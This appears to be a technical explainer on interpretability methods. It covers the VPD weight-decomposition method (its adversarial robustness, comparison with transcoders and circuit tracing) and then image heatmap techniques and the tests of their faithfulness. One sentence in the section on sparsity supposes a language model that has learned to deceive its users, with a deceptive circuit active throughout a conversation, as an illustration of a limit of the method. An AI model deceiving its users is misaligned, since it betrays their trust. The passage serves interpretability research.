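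For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that recovered 10% when it replaced one layer of GPT-4. They consider VPD's 8% to 27% favourable because VPD covers all the layers. However, the comparison is weak evidence because the two models differ so much in size and training.

The adversarial results are the weakest. KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that guessed evenly among all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would score at most 10.8, so by 160 steps the masked network was giving high probability to the wrong tokens. The adversary can change each part only to the extent that VPD has marked it as unneeded, so some combinations of supposedly irrelevant parts have a large effect.

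Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too much to ask. Suppose 100 inactive circuits each add a stray +0.1 or −0.1 to some quantity. These mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 1. An adversary that removed only the negative ones would raise the total to about 5, even though no single circuit was doing anything useful. To discourage this, their evaluation makes the adversary use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts, so it has to find faults that recur. They suspect that a decomposition could be much more robust than theirs, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. Until that is known, it is hard to say how far to trust an importance of 0.

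### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the loss rose at a given level of sparsity. Because a transcoder feature and a VPD subcomponent differ in size, they measured sparsity in three ways: active units per weight matrix or transcoder, active units needed to reconstruct one MLP layer's output, and total parameters in the active units. The loss rose less with VPD on all three measures.

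This comparison favoured VPD because it had been trained to reproduce the model's final predictions, which the test measures, while the transcoders had been trained, as usual, to reproduce each layer's output. The researchers therefore trained new transcoders to reproduce the final predictions. During training, some received the original model's activations ("clean inputs"), and others received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders ("inputs with errors"). A third group was trained to replace one layer at a time.

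| Method | Rise in loss when tested as trained | Rise in loss under a different test |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | as low as 0.18 | about 2.9 to 3.5, on inputs with errors |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | as low as 0.32 | about 1.6 to 2.2, on clean inputs |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | about 0.13 to 0.19 | about 0.56 to 0.99, with all four in place |
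| VPD, importance above 0 | about 0.32 to 0.42 | about 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD's lead disappears when the objectives are matched. The best transcoders beat it when the test resembles their training, but most of them fail badly when it doesn't. A transcoder trained on inputs with errors learns to compensate for those errors, so it no longer computes the same function as the layer it replaces. VPD's parts come from the original weights and have already been through many kinds of masking, which probably explains their stability. Transcoders may be the better choice for someone who only needs a sparse substitute under known conditions, but the failures in the right-hand column are a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what the original layer does.

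VPD's subcomponents did about as well on an intruder test of interpretability as transcoders trained in the usual way, and better than transcoders trained on the final predictions. In the test, a language model saw a set of texts that activated a subcomponent or feature, plus one that didn't, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The result held only after the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. They justify this cutoff by saying it barely affects the loss, and the losses of 2.94 and 2.95 in the earlier table support that.

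### Feature splitting

When a transcoder or sparse autoencoder has room for more features, it tends to replace a broad feature with several narrower ones. A feature for "water" might become separate features for lakes, rivers and rain. This is called feature splitting, and it means the number of features depends on the size the researcher happened to choose. In the extreme, every training example could have its own feature.

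VPD's rule about removing parts in any combination should prevent this. Suppose a mechanism that needs two subcomponents were split into a hundred narrow ones, with only one marked as needed for each input. Random and adversarial masks would leave many of the other 99 partly active. Their combined output would be too large and point in the wrong direction, so the loss would rise.

To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of available subcomponents. The number in use, meaning those active at least once per million tokens, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders, the number in use grew roughly in line with the number available.

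They also counted how many features in a smaller decomposition had more than one close match in a larger one. The share was 57.0% between transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features, and 2.7% between the smallest and largest versions of VPD. The VPD figure is weaker evidence than the steady number of parts in use, because VPD's parts don't match well between runs in general. Across runs that differed only in their random starting point, the most similar subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for their writing vectors and 0.52 for their reading vectors, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. Many subcomponents may not have even one good match, which would partly explain why so few have several.

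The differences between runs also bear on whether VPD has found the network's real mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a researcher can still use one of them to explain behaviour, but shouldn't describe its parts as the only true ones.

### Computations that span attention heads

Transcoders replace MLP layers, and researchers have struggled to extend such methods to attention. VPD treats attention matrices like any other weight matrices. Because these matrices contain the weights of all the heads in a layer, a single subcomponent can span several heads.

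One head in the model's second layer attends mostly to the previous token, so analysts would normally call it a "previous token head". Bushnaq and colleagues found that one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent produced this behaviour across several heads. The query subcomponent was needed at 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent at 99.8%. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query subcomponents had little effect. The heads involved seemed to carry mostly different information, although the evidence was weak.

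A more selective pair links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it". The query subcomponent responds strongly to most verbs of this type, but it is usually important only after words like "it" or "there". Its response has no effect without a matching word to attend to, so it rarely matters in phrases like "she is". The pair sometimes wrongly links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

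### Tracing and editing a prediction

Bushnaq and colleagues followed one prediction through the whole model. Given the opening "The princess lost", the model assigned a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word. They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserved this prediction, once with the easier test and once with random and adversarial masks.

The easier test left six subcomponents that were easy to interpret. Four carried a female attribute from "princess" to the next position, and the other two responded to "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. With only these six active at their assigned importance, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, but under adversarial masks it fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents can produce the answer, but they don't suppress the pathways that favour other words. The stricter search kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability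 under adversarial masks was 0.443, much closer to the original.

Bushnaq and colleagues believe that a large share of published circuits may also leave out much of the computation, because the searches that found them never tried adversarial removal. Gao and colleagues, for example, showed that their sparse models depend on the parts in each circuit, but did not show that the rest of the network was irrelevant.

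A good account of the weights should also let someone change them with predictable results. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and replaced its writing direction with the direction for the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small low-rank correction to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on 10 examples did less damage than the manual edit to the surrounding text but more to text in general. With 947 examples, it did less damage to both. They describe the task as cherry-picked, because the model had several subcomponents devoted to emoticons. Still, once the decomposition existed, the manual edit needed no training examples, and what it changed is clear.

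### Larger models and the assumption of sparsity

The main evidence comes from one small model. Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed a two-layer model trained on simple stories and found its components cleaner, so richer text may make decomposition harder. They list larger models and vision models as future work, so their results don't yet show whether VPD could split up an image classifier like the waterbird network or how it would perform on a language model with billions of parameters.

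The compute required is one obstacle. Based on Bushnaq and colleagues' figures for both training runs, the decomposition processed a quarter as many tokens as the original model had in training, and each step involved several passes through the network as well as the importance function. Targeted decomposition could reduce the compute by applying the method only to text that involves a behaviour of interest, such as closing brackets, and recovering only the subcomponents relevant to it. However, an analyst then learns nothing about mechanisms that the model doesn't use on this text, and a part that seems unneeded there may be essential elsewhere.

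Critics also doubt that transformers are sparse enough for this approach. VPD looks for parts that matter at a small share of tokens, but the mechanisms most worth finding may be active much of the time. For instance, if a model had learned to deceive its users, the circuit responsible might be active throughout a conversation. VPD can represent such mechanisms, as it does with the two nearly constant subcomponents for attending to recent tokens, but its loss penalises them. The 150 parts behind a single pronoun also suggest that faithful explanations may be long even in a very small model.

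## How does a heatmap assign importance to regions of an image?

A heatmap divides the credit for one output score, such as the score for "waterbird", among the pixels or regions of one image. Some methods calculate how the score responds to small changes in the pixels. Others cover parts of the image and run the network again to see how the score changes. Two methods can give different maps of the same image without either being wrong, because they define credit differently.

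### Gradients and saturation

Let f(x) be the network's score for an image x, and let xᵢ be the value of pixel i. The simplest heatmap assigns each pixel the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every pixel, so the map has the same resolution as the image. The analyst needs access to the network's weights.

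A common variant multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. If the score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, this product would be exactly what each pixel added. Deep networks are not weighted sums, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how badly gradients can fail with a function of a single variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

This function is 0 at x = 0, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 for all larger x. At x = 2 it is flat, so the gradient and the gradient times the input are both 0. Suppose x measures how much of a duck's bill is visible. At x = 2, showing slightly more or less of the bill doesn't change the score, so a gradient map would leave the bill dark, even though removing the bill entirely would lower the score from 1 to 0.

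This problem is known as saturation. SmoothGrad makes maps less speckled by averaging the gradient over copies of the image with random noise added. It helps with saturation only if the noise is large enough to reach the sloping part of the function.

### Integrated Gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by adding up gradients along a path instead of taking the gradient at one point. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image x′ and fades it in a straight line into the actual image x. The attribution to pixel i is

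IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In words, it is the pixel's total change multiplied by its average gradient along the way.

For the function above with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is ½ and the input changes by 2, so the attribution is 1. With a baseline of 1, the function is flat along the whole path, so the attribution is 0. A baseline of 0.5 gives an attribution of 0.5.

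These answers are all correct, but they answer different questions. Increasing the amount of bill from none to plenty raises the score by 1, but increasing it from enough to plenty doesn't change the score. When there are several pixels, their attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

The map again has the same resolution as the image, but it takes more computation than a plain gradient because a computer has to approximate the integral in steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximated the integral to within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking that the attributions add up to roughly the right total and using more steps if they don't.

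For images, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a black baseline, which contains no objects and usually scores near zero. But the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′), the difference between a pixel and its baseline value, is then zero for every black pixel in the photograph, so a coot's black plumage would receive no credit however much the network relied on it. Using a blurred image as the baseline, or averaging over baselines drawn from the training data, avoids this problem. These choices also change what "absent" means, so the maps measure importance relative to a different reference.

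### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a coarser map for convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel, that records where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM works on the channels of the last convolutional layer. It first gives each channel k a weight by averaging the gradient of the class score over the grid, and then adds up the weighted channels in each cell:

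αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ  Lᵢⱼ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

Here Aᵏᵢⱼ is the activation of channel k in cell (i, j), and Z is the number of cells.

Suppose that, for the class "waterbird", a channel that responds to bills has a weight of 2 and one that responds to grass has a weight of −1. A cell with a bill activation of 3 and a grass activation of 1 scores 6 − 1 = 5. A cell with no bill activation and a grass activation of 4 scores −4. The ReLU turns this into 0, so the map shows only cells where the evidence for "waterbird" outweighs the evidence against it.

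Averaging the gradient can also hide a channel that matters. If raising a channel's value in one cell increases the score and raising it in another lowers the score by the same amount, the channel's average weight is 0 and it is left out of the map. Sarpong and Commey describe a later variant, HiResCAM, that avoids this by applying each cell's gradient directly to that cell.

Grad-CAM needs one backward pass and access to the layer's activations. Its map has the same resolution as the layer's grid. In the convolutional network ResNet-50, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels ends up as a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell corresponds to a square about 32 pixels wide. Software usually enlarges the grid smoothly to cover the photograph, which makes the map look more precise than it is. The *Grad-CAM* paper sharpens the map by combining it with a finer one from another method.

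### Covering parts of the image

Perturbation methods need only the network's outputs, so they work even on a model that an analyst can't open. The simplest is occlusion, which covers one patch p at a time and records the drop in the score:

φₚ = f(x) − f(x without p)

For a photograph with 196 patches, this takes 197 runs of the network. Smaller patches give a finer map but need more runs.

Occlusion fails when two parts of the image can stand in for each other. Imagine a photograph with two ducks in different patches, and a network that outputs 1 if it can see at least one of them. This is the earlier function with two inputs:

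f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

where each input is 1 if the duck is visible and 0 if the analyst has covered it. Covering either duck leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives both of them 0.

RISE covers many regions at once. It generates N random masks, each of which leaves any given region visible with probability p, and computes

φᵢ = (1/Np) Σₙ f(xₙ) mₙᵢ

where xₙ is the image under mask n, and mₙᵢ is 1 if that mask leaves region i visible and 0 otherwise. This is approximately the average score over the images in which region i is visible. With p = ½, both ducks get 1. A patch of sky that has no effect gets 0.75, because three of the four ways of covering the ducks leave at least one in view. Only differences between RISE values are informative, then, and they don't divide up the score.

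LIME uses similar masked images but fits a simple model to the results:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …

where zᵢ is 1 if region i is visible. Masked images that resemble the original count for more in the fit, and the coefficients φᵢ become the heatmap. The regions are usually segments of similar colour, so the map is only as fine as the segmentation. If all four versions of the duck photograph counted equally, the best fit would be 0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂. This gives each duck ½, but it predicts a score of 1.25 for the full photograph when the actual score is 1.

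SHAP replaces LIME's weighting with one that yields Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The Shapley value of region i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where d is the number of regions, the sum runs over every set S of the other regions, and f(S) is the score with only S visible. The formula amounts to uncovering the regions one by one in every possible order and averaging how much region i adds when its turn comes. Whichever duck appears first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets ½. The values always add up to the difference between the full image and the fully covered one.

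An exact calculation for 196 patches would need 2¹⁹⁶ (about 10⁵⁹) versions of the photograph, so SHAP samples a small share of them.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients give matching results in the duck example, but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and actual values of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input that equals 1, because it is the smaller one at every point on the path. Shapley values give each input ½, because neither can raise the minimum alone. The researchers call the choice between these results somewhat subjective, and the function doesn't seem to determine which is right.

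| Method | Access to the model | Cost of one map | Finest detail | Credit for two ducks when either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Weights | One backward pass | Pixels | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | Weights | Usually 20 to 300 backward passes | Pixels | ½ and ½, from a baseline with no ducks |
| Grad-CAM | Weights and one layer's activations | One backward pass | Cells of that layer's grid | Depends on the layer |
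| Occlusion | Outputs | One run per patch | The covered patch | 0 and 0 |
| RISE | Outputs | One run per mask, with many masks | Regions of the masks | 1 and 1, with 0.75 for an irrelevant patch |
| LIME | Outputs | One run per mask, with many masks | Segments | ½ and ½ if all masks count equally |
| SHAP | Outputs | 2ᵈ runs if exact, fewer with sampling | The chosen regions | ½ and ½ |

All perturbation methods must also fill the area they cover. A grey square over a duck's head produces an image unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response may have little to do with the head. Some methods use a generative model to fill the gap with plausible content, but the result then depends on what that model generates.

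### Why attention weights are not an attribution

In a vision transformer, the class token's row of attention amounts Aᵢⱼ can be displayed as a heatmap of how much that token attends to each patch. These amounts don't determine each patch's effect on the score, because a head adds Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ, which also depends on W_O W_V xⱼ.

Suppose the class token attends to a patch of sky with a weight of 0.7, to the duck with 0.2 and to a tree with 0.1. With a weight of 1, the vectors that the head carries over from these patches would change the "waterbird" score by 0.1, 3 and −2. Multiplying these values by the attention weights gives contributions of 0.07, 0.6 and −0.2, so the sky is the brightest patch on the attention map even though it affects the score least.

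*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) adds that attention maps leave out the effects of every other kind of layer. They are also the same for every label, so a photograph of a duck and a dog would have the same map for "duck" and "dog". A map from a late layer also leaves out the mixing of patches in earlier layers.

Attention rollout addresses the mixing. It averages the attention matrices over the heads in each block, adds the identity matrix I to represent what each token keeps of its own vector, and multiplies the results:

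C = (I + A₁)(I + A₂) … (I + A_B)

where block 1 is the closest to the output. If the class token draws 0.5 from patch 1, and patch 1 had earlier drawn 0.4 from patch 2, this route adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the credit for patch 2. But rollout still treats all attention as positive evidence and still gives one map for all labels. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of visual explanation methods, also criticises it for assuming that information flows linearly through the network.

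### Relevance propagation through attention

Chefer and colleagues instead built on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the chosen label at the output and passes relevance back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. For example, if a unit with a relevance of 1 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get 0.75 and 0.25.

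Proportional shares can become unstable in transformers, which contain negative values and add each layer's output to the residual stream. If the stream contributes 101 and the layer contributes −100, the sum is 1, and the proportional shares are 101 and −100. The total is still 1, but the shares can grow enormous over several layers. The rescaling rule in Chefer and colleagues' paper turns them into about 0.50 and 0.50, which keeps the numbers stable but hides the fact that the two contributions opposed each other.

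The method then replaces rollout's attention matrices with

Āᵦ = I + mean over heads of (∇Aᵦ ⊙ Rᵦ)⁺

where Rᵦ is the relevance that reaches the attention matrix of block b, ∇Aᵦ is the gradient of the class score with respect to that matrix, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign removes negative products. Both R and ∇A depend on the label, so "duck" and "dog" get different maps. Multiplying the matrices for all blocks and taking the class token's row gives one number per patch.

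With 16-pixel patches, the scores form a 14-by-14 grid, which the method enlarges to the size of the photograph. Multiplying across blocks mattered less than the new matrices. Using only the block closest to the output lowered the overlap with hand-drawn object outlines from 79.7% to 78.3% of pixels.

Grad-CAM is harder to apply to transformers. The label scores depend only on the class token's final vector, so their gradient with respect to every patch's final vector is zero. Chefer and colleagues had to apply Grad-CAM to the attention in the last block to get a map.

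Later work by the same researchers extended relevance propagation to models that combine images with text. AttnLRP (2024) adapts LRP's rules to attention, and Grad-ECLIP explains the similarity scores of models such as CLIP. Both have since become the basis for methods that analyze pairs of tokens.

### What a correct map leaves out

A heatmap that highlights a lake shows which region to test, but not whether the network responded to the water's colour or its ripples. Covering the lake with a grey square removes both, so telling them apart requires changing the colour while leaving the ripples in place.

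Fine-grained maps sometimes hint at which property of a region the network uses. When Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, Integrated Gradients gave the edges of lesions positive credit and their interiors negative credit. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundaries of lesions. This is a reasonable guess, but a person still had to infer it from the map.

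Heatmaps also don't show how regions work together. The ducks each received ½ when either one was enough for a score of 1. They would also receive ½ each if the network needed both, or if it averaged the two patches. Integrated Gradients and SHAP give the same map in all three cases, even though covering one duck would affect the three networks' scores differently.

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, recover the difference by asking how the credit for one region depends on the others. They compute an ordinary attribution for region i while covering and uncovering region j. The change in i's credit, averaged over the ways of covering the remaining regions, is j's "meta-attribution" to i. Region i's credit with everything else covered is its individual effect, and the two kinds of number add up to the original attribution. Applied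 to SHAP values, the method separates the three networks:

| How the network uses the two patches | Original credit per duck | Score with one duck covered | Individual effect of a duck | Effect of the other duck on its credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | ½ | 0 | 0 | +½ |
| Averages them | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Needs either one | ½ | 1 | 1 | −½ |

The same procedure works with AttnLRP and Grad-ECLIP. On a small transformer trained to add integers, AttnLRP gave a minus sign and the 5 after it attributions of opposite sign. The meta-attributions showed that the minus sign accounted for most of the credit for the 5, which makes sense because the minus sign reverses the 5's effect on the sum. However, a photograph with 196 patches has 196 × 195 = 38,220 ordered pairs, which is too many to read without grouping the patches first.

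A heatmap covers a single image, so a bright bill in one photograph doesn't show that the network would use the bill if the lake were missing. Comparing maps can suggest a general rule. Sundararajan and colleagues, for example, noticed that a question classifier associated the word "charles" with yes-or-no questions. But confirming such a rule requires new inputs.

Integrated Gradients also produces the same map for any two networks that give the same outputs on every input, even if their mechanisms differ. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted this property, which they call implementation invariance, because they thought credit for an output should not depend on irrelevant details of the network.

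Sources disagree about whether LRP also gives the same attributions for any two networks with the same outputs. Sarpong and Commey list LRP as invariant in this sense under its standard rules, while *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says it is not. The evidence favours the latter, since Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks with the same outputs but different LRP attributions. A difference between two LRP maps may therefore reflect the networks' internal arrangement rather than what they respond to, though someone who wants to study mechanisms may not mind this.

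### Adding concepts to the map

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between "where" and "what". Heatmaps show where the important regions are, while concept methods name what the network represents but often don't locate it in the image.

Concept relevance propagation closes part of this gap by restricting LRP's backward pass so that relevance flows only through a chosen channel or group of channels in a hidden layer. The resulting map shows the share of the credit that passed through them. If a channel responds to ripples, the map shows where ripples contributed to the "waterbird" output. Someone still has to establish what the channel responds to, usually by looking at example images.

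ConEx instead starts with names of visual attributes, which a language model lists for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. A segmentation model then searches that class's images for each attribute. ConEx keeps an attribute if it appears in at least 15% of those images and passes a 20% threshold for overlap with the object. For ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, this left 3,602 concepts. Each concept's vector is the average activation of 100 segments that show the concept minus the average activation of 100 segments that show other concepts.

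For a new photograph, ConEx computes how strongly each cell of the last convolutional layer matches the concept vector, on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies this match by the LRP relevance that passes through the channels associated with the concept. A cell that matches "yellow beak" at 0.9 and has a relevance of 0.5 scores 0.45. If its relevance were 0, it would score 0 even though the beak is there. The multiplication is meant to separate concepts that are merely present from those that contributed to the label.

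ConEx then blanks out the region where it found the concept and measures the relative drop in the label's probability. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2 gives the concept a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The final map is the weighted sum of the concept maps.

In a 58-person study, participants matched a highlighted concept to the right set of examples 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% and 34% with two earlier concept methods. ConEx's final map also scored slightly better than ordinary heatmaps on the researchers' own faithfulness tests.

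However, blanking out a yellow beak removes its shape and texture along with its colour. The drop in probability shows that the region mattered, but not that its colour did, even though the label "yellow beak" suggests this. Requiring the channels to match the concept narrows the possibilities, but a channel may respond to several properties that usually occur together.

The choice of concepts is a more serious problem for finding a classifier's faults. ConEx builds its list from attributes of the class and discards those that don't overlap enough with the object, so "lake" would probably not be on the list for "waterbird". Elisha and colleagues consider it a strength that the method excludes spurious correlations. But if a classifier does rely on the lake, a map that excludes it would be wrong, though easier to read.

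ConEx produces concept maps only for convolutional networks. For vision transformers, it can rank concepts for a whole class but doesn't locate them in an individual image. Elisha and colleagues say this is mainly because attention mixes information from different patches and because a small feature, such as a bird's beak, may be split across several patches.

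## How well do image heatmaps reflect what the model did?

Heatmap methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Nobody has a correct heatmap to check them against, because making one would require already knowing how the network reached its decision. Researchers have therefore invented many indirect tests. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, collected 362 publications on automatic metrics for explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups, but found no agreed standard.

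### Overlap with the object

The easiest test compares a heatmap with a box or outline a person has drawn around the object. Chefer and colleagues' figure of 79.7% came from a test of this kind. Such tests assume that the network used the object.

Overlap measures how well a heatmap agrees with the person who drew the outline. If the waterbird network relied entirely on the lake, a faithful map would fail the overlap test because it would highlight nothing inside the outline of the duck, while a map that ignored the network and highlighted anything resembling an animal would pass. Overlap is most misleading when a network has learned something people didn't expect, which is also when a heatmap would be most useful.

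Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a surprising map could come from a faulty explanation method or a flawed model, and you can't tell which by looking at the map. A map that looks right leaves the same doubt. Overlap between the map and the object is evidence about faithfulness only if there is separate evidence that the network used the object, which synthetic image sets such as FunnyBirds try to provide.

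### Randomising the weights

A faithful heatmap, also called a saliency map, should at least depend on the network's weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing trained weights with random ones, working from the output back to the input, and comparing each new map with the original. Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photographs, was randomized in 17 steps. By the end, the network contained nothing it had learned, so a map that still looked the same could not help anyone find a fault in the trained network.

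Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, gave almost the same map throughout. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which sharpens Grad-CAM's coarse map by multiplying it by one from Guided Backpropagation.

Another test used networks trained to memorise shuffled labels. These networks reached 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, although the networks had learned no general link between a digit's shape and its label.

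The maps that failed closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no trained network. Adebayo and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on a network with a single convolutional layer. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is the same across a plain sky but changes at the edge of a duck, so the edge stands out even if the filter is random.

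Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input gave mixed results because both multiply by the pixel values. For example, four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1 and gradients of 3, −2, 1 and −4 give products of 0, 0, 1 and −4. If random weights change the gradients to 2, 5, −3 and 1, the products become 0, 0, −3 and 1. Ignoring the signs, both maps highlight the same two pixels, even though positive and negative evidence have changed places. In the experiment, the shape of a bird remained visible after several blocks were randomised, but the rank correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Integrated Gradients therefore passes only if the analyst keeps the signs.

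Later researchers objected to using this test to rank methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replaced the highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred copies and tracked the output. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient methods on this measure, although they had done badly under randomisation.

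Part of the discrepancy comes from noise. SSIM, a common measure of similarity between maps, depends on how the two maps vary together. A map of pure noise doesn't vary with any other map, so it gets a nearly ideal score for "changing" while containing no information about the network. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of why they do well.

Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the early layers don't respond to a flat stretch of water, no later layer can respond to it either, whatever its weights, so a faithful heatmap should leave the water dark before and after the randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group with the same number of activations, Binder and colleagues' formula puts the chance that both raise a randomly weighted unit's value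 and the weaker group raises it more at about 3% at most. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should change little too.

These arguments are strongest for partial randomisation. Guided Backpropagation still gave nearly the same map when every layer was random and the model retained nothing it had learned. That remains serious evidence against the method, though perhaps not conclusive. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) designed tasks on which guided and plain backpropagation did equally well, so the choice of images seems to matter too. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to check whether the weights affect a map at all.

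Some newer work still concludes more from this test than it supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised a transformer called HiT and found that its maps changed a great deal. It concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but a map of noise would also have passed the test.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

Deletion tests check a map against the network's output. The analyst replaces the map's highest-scored pixels first and records the class score as more of the image disappears. If the map is right, the class score should fall quickly. For example, if removing three patches in one map's order lowers the score from 9 to 4, then 2, then 1, the total is 7. If another map's order gives 8, 6 and 1, the total is 15, so the first map is better. Insertion tests start with an image made entirely of replacement pixels and restore the original ones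 in order of importance, so a higher total is better.

These tests, like perturbation methods, produce images that differ from anything in the training data. If the score falls, the cause may be the missing bill or the grey square that covers it. The square hides the bill, but it also adds edges and a colour, which the network processes as input. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested a ResNet-50 on images consisting only of common replacement patterns, and the network predicted a class with high confidence for several of them.

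### Which replacement pixels?

Picard and colleagues then tested how much the choice of replacement, or baseline, affects which heatmap method ranks best. They scored more than 15 methods on ResNet-50 and compared 11 baselines, including zeros, random noise, average colours, shuffled pixels and images with part of their frequency content scrambled. The Deletion ranking varied so much between baselines that a researcher could choose a baseline to favour a particular method.

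The problem arises even in a linear model. Suppose the score is 2a + 6b, where a and b are the brightness of two pixels. If a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the score is 1.8 + 1.2 = 3. A plain gradient map ranks b higher because 6 is more than 2, while gradient-times-input ranks a higher because 1.8 is more than 1.2.

| Replacement | Scores if a goes first | Scores if b goes first | Better map under Deletion |
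|---|---|---|---|
| Set the pixel to 0 | 1.2, then 0 (total 1.2) | 1.8, then 0 (total 1.8) | Gradient-times-input |
| Darken the pixel by 0.1 | 2.8, then 2.2 (total 5.0) | 2.4, then 2.2 (total 4.6) | Gradient |

Both maps are accurate about the model. One ranks pixels by the effect of removing them, and the other by the effect of changing them slightly. The baseline determines which effect the test measures.

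Picard and colleagues prove that, for any linear model with a baseline of zero, the best order is the one that gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all produce. They also claim that the plain gradient is best when the baseline adds random noise between 0 and 1, but that proof seems to contain a sign error. Such noise raises each pixel by ½ on average, so starting with the largest positive weights would raise the score fastest, and the aim is to lower it. The broader conclusion doesn't depend on this proof, as the darkening example shows.

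Insertion rankings were much more stable on ResNet-50, but probably because the score relies heavily on images unlike those the network was trained on. The researchers measured how unusual each edited image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's activations. On average, 80% of the Insertion score came from images outside the training distribution, whereas most of the Deletion score came from images close to it. Insertion may therefore favour maps that quickly restore something resembling a photograph. On a vision transformer, Insertion depended more on the baseline, and Deletion was as unreliable as before. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the Deletion score from the Insertion score, but rankings by that difference also varied with the baseline.

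Among the baselines in common use, those that remove more information also produce stranger images. A generative model can fill the gap with realistic content, but that content may be exactly what the analyst meant to remove. If a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, a faithful map highlights the snow. The test then deletes the snow, and the generative model paints in new snow. The network's score for "husky" stays high, so the faithful map does badly. In another example, one map selected pixels at random and another selected them in a structured way. The generative model rebuilt essentially the same picture from both, so the two maps got the same Deletion score.

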